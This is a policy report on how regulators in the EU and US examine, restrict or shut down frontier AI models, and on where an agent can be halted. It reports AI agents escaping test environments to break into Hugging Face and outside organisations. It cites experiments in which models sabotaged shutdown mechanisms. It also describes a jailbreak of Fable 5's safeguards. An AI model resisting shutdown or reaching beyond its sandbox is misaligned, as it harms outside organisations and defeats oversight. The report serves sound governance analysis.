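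The Commission set out a more detailed procedure for fines in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. The draft allowed only 14, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The observations may run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing or for a hearing officer, the official who protects companies' procedural rights in EU competition cases.

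The fixed waiting periods total about five weeks, with two before a measure and three more before a fine for ignoring it. The Commission largely controls how long the rest of the process takes.

A developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents, but they cannot share them with the developer's own staff. This protects confidential information but can reduce accuracy, because the engineers who built a model may be the most likely to notice a mistake in a test of it.

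### Employee-level access and independent experts

METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate what they could see inside AI companies, but the Commission can decide this for itself. The Implementing Regulation lets it demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can also inspect and change the system's internal state while they use the model. Their access may match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees.

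AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft's employee standard because companies give their staff different levels of access. It proposed limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate, PPC Land reports, and complained that developers could not contest the terms before complying. The final text keeps the employee standard and requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It creates no special procedure for contesting the terms, though a developer could invoke its general right to be heard. The developer could also go to court, because the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

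The Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging that could track its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. If the AI Office sent a model 5,000 questions about making weapons, a developer that recorded them could train the model to refuse those questions but leave similar ones unaddressed, and the next test would show a false improvement. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so disabling them creates a security risk just when outsiders have access to the weights. It also leaves the developer without its own record if it later disputes what the evaluators did. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had asked the Commission to do more to safeguard the integrity and security of models. The draft would have let the Commission demand that developers "disable and remove" logging, while the final version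 lets it demand only that they "disable" it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout. Developers can object to an appointment, and the Commission can end it if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

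These rules could make it difficult to appoint the people who know frontier models best. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. If the Commission wanted to appoint any of them before late 2027, it would have to take those agreements into account, but the regulation does not require it to exclude them.

The AI Office may want to use this access for longer examinations as well as single tests. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

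### Whether the AI Act supports an interim ban

The Commission's fastest power, under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, is to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The measures include keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

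Article 5(3) sets no expiry date for a ban. It requires both a breach of the Act and a danger, so it would not cover a developer that followed every rule but still produced a dangerous model.

It is unclear whether the AI Act allows such a ban. The Commission adopted the regulation under Article 92(6) of the Act, which authorises detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which authorises detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's introductory recitals do not explain the ban. Under EU law, an implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it, and a market ban looks like more than a detail. The ban also comes before proceedings open, whereas Article 101(6) covers the proceedings.

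The Commission's best defence is probably that Article 5(3) only describes how to use an existing power quickly. Article 93 already lets it request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and the rules incorporated by Article 94 already allow urgent measures without a prior hearing. The wording on urgency in Article 5(3) supports this view because it closely follows the 2019 law on product inspections. However, the regulation does not cite Article 93 as its basis, and it lets the Commission "order" what Article 93 lets it "request". Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so to punish disobedience the Commission would have to treat the ban as an Article 93 measure or prove the underlying breach.

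A court might find that the AI Act implies a power to impose interim measures, as happened in competition law. Jones Day's *European Commission Revives "Interim Measures" in Antitrust Investigations* (2019) recounts that the Commission first gained this power from a court ruling in 1980. Legislators wrote it into competition law only later. But the EU's recent laws on digital markets and online platforms also expressly provide for interim measures, so their absence from the AI Act looks more like a choice than an oversight.

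Published comments on the draft do not resolve the question. The law firm CMS described the draft as empowering the Commission to order interim measures. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, welcomed the legal certainty the draft would bring. CCIA Europe, however, asked for more certainty and stronger rights of defence. The first developer to receive a ban would probably ask a court to decide.

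The court might also suspend the ban while it considered the case, as happened in 2001 to interim measures in a competition case involving IMS Health. The Commission had to withdraw those measures, and the law firm Jones Day described the Commission's power to impose them as dormant from then until 2019.

Interim measures can be slow even when their legal basis is clear. The Commission used its express power in competition law to act against Meta for excluding rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* reports that Meta introduced the ban in October 2025 and restored access in March 2026, after the Commission intervened. Meta then charged a fee that, in the Commission's preliminary view, had much the same effect as the ban.

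### The first requests

The Commission started with the mildest of its new powers, requesting information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in late August 2026 the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

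In October, attention turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations without authorisation during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

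On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

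### The research exemption

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argued in October that this puts the two companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but legislators meant that phrase to describe planned trials outside the laboratory, and it does not fit well when an agent reaches the real world by accident.

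The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Much of that development happens before sale, so a very broad exemption would leave the duty with little effect. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

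Both readings are plausible, and the answer may depend on which model escaped. The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on the EU market than if it was an unreleased prototype, since the exemption covers only activity before release.

Timing could also help OpenAI. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for the intrusion itself would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date.

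Even if the Commission wins these arguments, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, suits the incidents poorly. Neither escape began with a customer, and a withdrawn model could keep running in its developer's own test environment. Requesting better isolation of test environments would address the cause more directly, but because this is a measure against systemic risk, the Commission would first need an evaluation.

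### Investigator and judge in one institution

The EU's combined arrangement needs no handover between authorities and gives developers reason to take the Commission's first questions seriously. These advantages are mostly potential so far. By 6 December, four months after it gained its powers, the Commission had by its own account done no more than send requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It may not be holding back, since the companies needed time to reply and the research exemption is a real legal obstacle. But the delay shows that removing the handover does not by itself produce a quick decision. The combined arrangement may also discourage candour. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents and then received formal requests, so another developer may volunteer less.

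The risk that the Commission will judge its own case grows with each step. Officials who found a developer's documents inadequate may help decide whether the model needs testing, and then whether the results justify a withdrawal or a fine. The Implementing Regulation has no equivalent of the US rule that keeps investigators out of the final decision in formal hearings. The Commission could adopt such a rule itself, because Article 88 lets it decide its own internal organisation.

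The AI Board can object and the scientific panel can raise an alert, but neither outside body can block or compel a decision. The panel is also not fully separate from the investigation. The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, and the regulation does not specifically bar it from choosing someone who voted for the alert. The panel is still new. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

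Leniency is a risk as well as overreach. Under Article 1, in the text that ETO AGORA hosts, the Act's purposes include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and supporting innovation, as well as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Like the old US Atomic Energy Commission, the European Commission may find that promoting an industry conflicts with regulating it, for example if restricting a model would disrupt European businesses that rely on it.

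The Court of Justice is the main external check, and it is strongest on fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. It can annul an unlawful order to withdraw a model, but it does not choose a better measure in its place. The court can also be slow, as when it ruled on who had legally made the decision to sell Banco Popular seven years after the sale. A developer can recover a fine after a long case, but not the customers it lost in the meantime, so a court's power to suspend a measure early may matter more to the developer than the final judgment.

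The Commission can ban an AI model without any other body's agreement. When Banco Popular was sold, by contrast, the Commission approved the sale after another body had already done so.

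## The US order of June 2026 and other interventions without an inspection regime

No US law gives a federal agency the power, which the European Commission has, to examine an AI model and then take it off the market. In 2026 federal officials intervened anyway, by using laws written for other purposes or by asking companies to hold back models. The most drastic case was the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers three days after their release.

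### Three days from release to withdrawal

The model behind both products is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had released its first Mythos model in April, but only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how trust between Anthropic and the administration broke down over which organisations got access. Officials had approved 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, when Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access after officials asked it to. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says the administration threatened export controls over this access, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic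 acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a shutdown would hurt Amazon too.

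The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or take the models down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow, and asked for more time and information. At 5.21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

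### Two accounts of the same Friday

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who publicly defended the order. Anthropic put more of its case in writing, though it had an obvious interest in how the events were portrayed. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico reconstruction, quotes both sides, who disagree on nearly every important point.

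| Question | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the release? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the new executive order on AI | Officials explicitly approved it | The administration and the UK AI Security Institute both reviewed Fable 5 beforehand |
| Did Anthropic have a choice? | Officials begged it for hours to cooperate | Officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Several calls took place before the letter arrived |
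| How serious was the bypass? | It made a cyber weapon usable | It exposed minor flaws that were already known | An outside expert who read Amazon's report thought the response far out of line |
| Was there a link to China? | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access | Officials never raised this with the company | Lutnick's letter concerned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere |

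The suspicion about a China-linked group rests on one unnamed source in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Lutnick's stated reason is better documented, because reporters obtained his letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a fear that diversion might happen, not evidence that it had.

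On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It later tested the technique on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

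If those results are right, the suspension denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. But the results cover only what Amazon's researchers extracted. Officials could reasonably fear that a technique that produced routine security work would produce something worse with more effort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the officials' version, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Outsiders could not tell which version was right without the government's evidence.

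### Who had examined the models

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

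It is much less clear that this work influenced the order. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that Amazon's warning went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. A White House official told Politico that the administration had run the findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". The NSA had at most a day for this check and reportedly already favoured controls.

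In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the law did not require it.

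Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's evaluators rated the safeguards more highly than the officials who intervened did. Both views could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw. But Kessler pointed to CAISI as the source of such assessments and cited no CAISI finding against Fable 5.

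### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government early access, and choose the first outside users together with officials. The standards agency that houses CAISI has only a consulting role.

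Designating a model as "covered" has no legal consequence. The order does not require the developer to submit the model for testing or to delay its release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what one section of the order authorises, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law without breaching the order, even though the result was close to what Section 3(c) seemed to rule out. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the order either, because under Section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights.

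Several people told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the order's first test case. The complaint that Anthropic did not honour the order is hard to assess because the tests and framework were not due until 1 August. On 12 June, the government and Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow, and they understood the expected cooperation differently.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators had written on 3 August to ask which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal.

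### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick issued the June order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect immediately, without public consultation, so they suit emergencies.

The law is harder to apply to a hosted model, because the customer receives only text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One provision that Lutnick relied on concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet his order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. To cover foreigners inside the United States, he needed the rule that releasing controlled technology to them counts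 as an export to their home country. The essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as such a release, since the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply may be that a rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of another model's answers to acquire some of that model's abilities. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

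Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and finds the authority at least plausible. Some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology, which could justify blocking them. But a ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

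A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may not settle the question until officials use the power again.

### What Anthropic had to show

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so its earlier return fits a concern about who could use the model better than a concern about the hole in Fable 5's safeguards.

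No official had published a standard that the models had to meet. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI was able to test this specific fix, and did. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. None of these promises would have fixed the flaw in Fable 5, so general cooperation probably mattered too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

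Anthropic's proposal for the next such dispute is a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this could become part of a trigger for intervention. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models or run them for customers, so a government would want to set its own threshold.

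### A delayed launch, a blacklisting and a request to pause research

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whom it had identified to the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman explaining that the government had requested the limited launch, which he called "bad news". OpenAI also complained that such reviews were not sustainable. By 8 July officials had agreed to a wide release.

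No law required OpenAI to wait. The voluntary testing agreements gave officials a reason to be involved, but they may not fully explain why the company waited. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, when the June order showed what a company risked by saying no.

The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, not a safety finding. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its models for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". On 3 March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first US business to receive that label. The designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon but left the models on sale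 to everyone else.

Two federal courts have reached opposite results. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that updates its models has that ability, so the argument could also apply to Anthropic's rivals. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

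In the newest case, *The New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, announced new safeguards in their models and restrictions on who could see the findings, but no pause.

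The NSA has more expertise in this subject than almost any other body, so its request may rest on better evidence than the June order did. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may want to be the only one to know about a weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The request could also make companies less candid, because OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered what they knew and the agency responded by asking them to stop.

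### Arbitrary power or an answer to an emergency

Critics on the left and the right make much the same objection, that the government has not publicly explained its decisions. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what made them safe again. It dislikes formal licensing but thinks this approach is worse, because a licensing agency at least has to give reasons and allow appeals. Sexton asks whether officials would have responded the same way to a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which he considers similar to Fable 5. An administration official had told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, which would be a good answer if the government published the comparison.

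The suspicion of retaliation is hard to prove or dismiss. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. But Rozenshtein quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The security concerns were also real, and officials can act for mixed reasons. A public finding that compared Fable 5 with rival models would have made the order easier to defend, whatever the motives behind it.

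*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who fears that developers will now tell the government less about their models. Amazon may also hesitate to give another warning if it did not expect this one to take a partner's product off the market.

The officials defend the order on the grounds that they could not wait for Congress. A credible company had shown them how to get around a model's safeguards, and the developer had warned about the model's hacking abilities. If the danger was real, debate would have given attackers more time with the model, whereas a mistaken suspension could be reversed, and this suspension was lifted after 18 days. Some critics accept part of this argument. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory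 process. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to create a temporary power of this kind.

This defence is stronger for the first few days than for what came later. Urgency can excuse a letter without details on a Friday afternoon, but it does not explain why officials could not give Anthropic a written account of the evidence the following week, or tell the public afterwards why they had changed their minds. The defence also covers only the first such order. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. By then the improvised response had become a standing threat, though the government still calls the framework voluntary.

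### What a handover from CAISI would have changed

A law could have required the Commerce Department to obtain a written finding from CAISI before restricting a model, or within three days afterwards in an emergency. Under such a law, CAISI's evaluators would have had to answer the central question of whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. Anthropic answered it by running the same requests on several other models, and CAISI could probably have done the same within days. Lutnick would have needed another reason for the order if CAISI's results had matched Anthropic's, while contradictory results would have left the company with a much weaker case for keeping Fable 5 online.

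A finding would also have shown that the two models raised different concerns. Anthropic deliberately gave vetted partners Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to suspend Mythos 5. The telecoms company's presence on Anthropic's list of users might have been a reason, but the remedy was to shorten the list. If CAISI had named the test that Fable 5 failed, Anthropic would have known from the first day which test it had to pass.

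Other problems would have remained. A technical finding cannot make a chatbot's answer count as an export, and it would not have helped Anthropic sort its users by nationality. CAISI could have said little about a suspected China-linked group, because the suspicion came from elsewhere in the government. CAISI would also have been reporting within Lutnick's own department, on a budget that Sexton puts at $15 million. A commerce secretary determined to act could have overruled or pressured the evaluators, although publishing their findings would have made either harder to hide.

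Someone would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule that any bypass justifies withdrawal would take every frontier model off the market. CAISI can measure what a bypass lets users do, but deciding which bypasses justify withdrawal is a political choice.

The rule would not have applied to the GPT-5.6 delay or the cryptography request, because neither involved an order. It might encourage officials to make more requests and issue fewer orders, since a request would not require a finding.

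## Carrying out an order to modify, restrict or shut down a model

An order takes a model out of use only if someone who controls the model, or something the model depends on, carries out the order. After the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026, Anthropic's own staff cut off the customers. The department could have sought penalties if Anthropic had refused, but it could not itself have shut down the service.

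The gap between authority and capacity that Perez describes also runs the other way. In July 2026 Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its own systems, but it could not order OpenAI to switch them off. EU law can move the duty to act away from the company best able to perform it. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes over the original provider's legal duties for that system, although the original provider may still run the underlying model. The original provider must help the business show that the system complies with the AI Act, but the Act does not mention help with stopping the system.

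### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent combines a model with an ordinary computer program. The model only produces output, such as a request to make a payment, while the program holds the passwords and carries out the request. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. The program runs on a rented cloud server and sends questions to a model on the developer's servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such an agent.

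| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | The model produces nothing further | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The agent loses a tool, such as a payment system | The program may retry or use another tool |
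| The program's server | That organisation or its cloud provider | The program stops | Someone can restart it elsewhere, and the model still serves other customers |
| The model's servers | The developer | The model answers no more requests | The program keeps running, with some actions under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | The model has nothing to run on | Export controls limit who can buy chips, not what existing chips do |
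| The power supply | The utility or data centre | The equipment shuts down | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may destroy logs |

The hospital can cancel the agent's passwords in minutes, but the model will keep running for the developer's other customers. The developer can stop the model for everyone. Halting the model at any of the six places does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an order to a supplier, making a payment, sending a message or changing a record.

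None of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for halting a model at several places at once. The EU's AI Act sets out who must notify whom when a high-risk system is dangerous, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The list of six is not complete either. In the July incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store might have broken up their joint attack without stopping any of the agents.

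A halt can also create danger. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. Air then leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A hospital's supplies or a power grid may likewise depend on the agent that manages them, so whoever stops the agent needs to know what will take over.

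Telling an agent to stop is not a reliable substitute for outside control. In experiments that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues found that some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's. Those tests were artificial, and resistance was much rarer, at about 16%, in a set of more realistic scenarios. Agents can also obey a stop command from the wrong person. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who gives it and a mechanism that the agent cannot block.

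### What stopped harmful AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to see how often anything stops a harmful system. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents as of May 2026 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Where they disagreed, Perez decided the classification himself or applied rules he had fixed beforehand. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

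Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as stopping the system, so many of these systems may have gone out of use later. Companies ended 76 of the remaining 241 incidents, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, ended only 32.

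In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. Perez judged that in 506 of those, the means of stopping the system existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. The other 126 lacked the technology.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
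|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| *All of the above, by type of system:* | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The difference comes largely from how much time there is to act. A court's risk-scoring software can do harm for years, and its operator could switch it off on any day, but nobody can make the operator do so. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky. An official with full legal authority could not have prevented the crash in the seconds available. Only a system that recognised the lorry and braked could have, and nobody had built one.

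The result for agents needs careful interpretation because most of the 30 that lacked the technology were vehicles (15) or robots (8). Only six were software agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A software agent can act as fast as a car, but it usually depends on accounts and servers that somebody could shut down.

The overall 80% share missing authority also depends on one of Perez's rules. He classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking authority, although he accepted that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. This rule appears in both language models' stated reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as lacking technology instead, the share missing authority would fall to about 41%. The rule matters much less for physical harms and agents, where missing technology was already the main gap.

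The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. The two models agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez resolved the differences. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. The study is good evidence that stops are rare among reported harms, but it is not good evidence of how often stops fail across all AI systems.

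### Fixes, limits and shutdowns compared

An authority that can have its order carried out must still choose what to order.

| | Required fix | Limit on access | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or months to design and test; quick to install on a hosted model | Hours, if the developer can already tell users apart | Hours for a hosted model |
| Reversibility | Easy if the developer keeps the old version | Easy | Easy at first, but not after deletion |
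| Harm to dependent users | Small, unless the fix blocks useful work | Falls on the excluded users | Falls on everyone |
| Checking compliance | Needs new tests of the model | Needs records of who used it | Easy for a public service; hard for internal use |

These measures can follow one another, as when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 and brought it back with a new classifier more than two weeks later. The harm to users depends on whether they have a substitute. Perez recommends that hospitals, banks and utilities stay able to provide a minimum service, such as triaging patients, without AI. He found no law that requires this.

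Shutting down a model disrupts users more than modifying or restricting it, but for a public service, a shutdown is also the easiest measure to check from outside. Officials can easily see that a website has closed, but they need good inspectors to tell whether retraining has removed a dangerous ability. An authority without such inspectors may therefore order a shutdown where a fix would be enough.

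### The grounding and return of the 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-developed procedure for stopping a product and returning it to use. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA issued its order without waiting to establish the cause. The order took effect immediately, although aircraft in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

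The fault lay in flight-control software and in how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. The FAA's own certification had failed to catch the problem. Boeing and the airlines therefore had to change the aircraft and retrain pilots as well as changing the software, and the FAA had to review the work.

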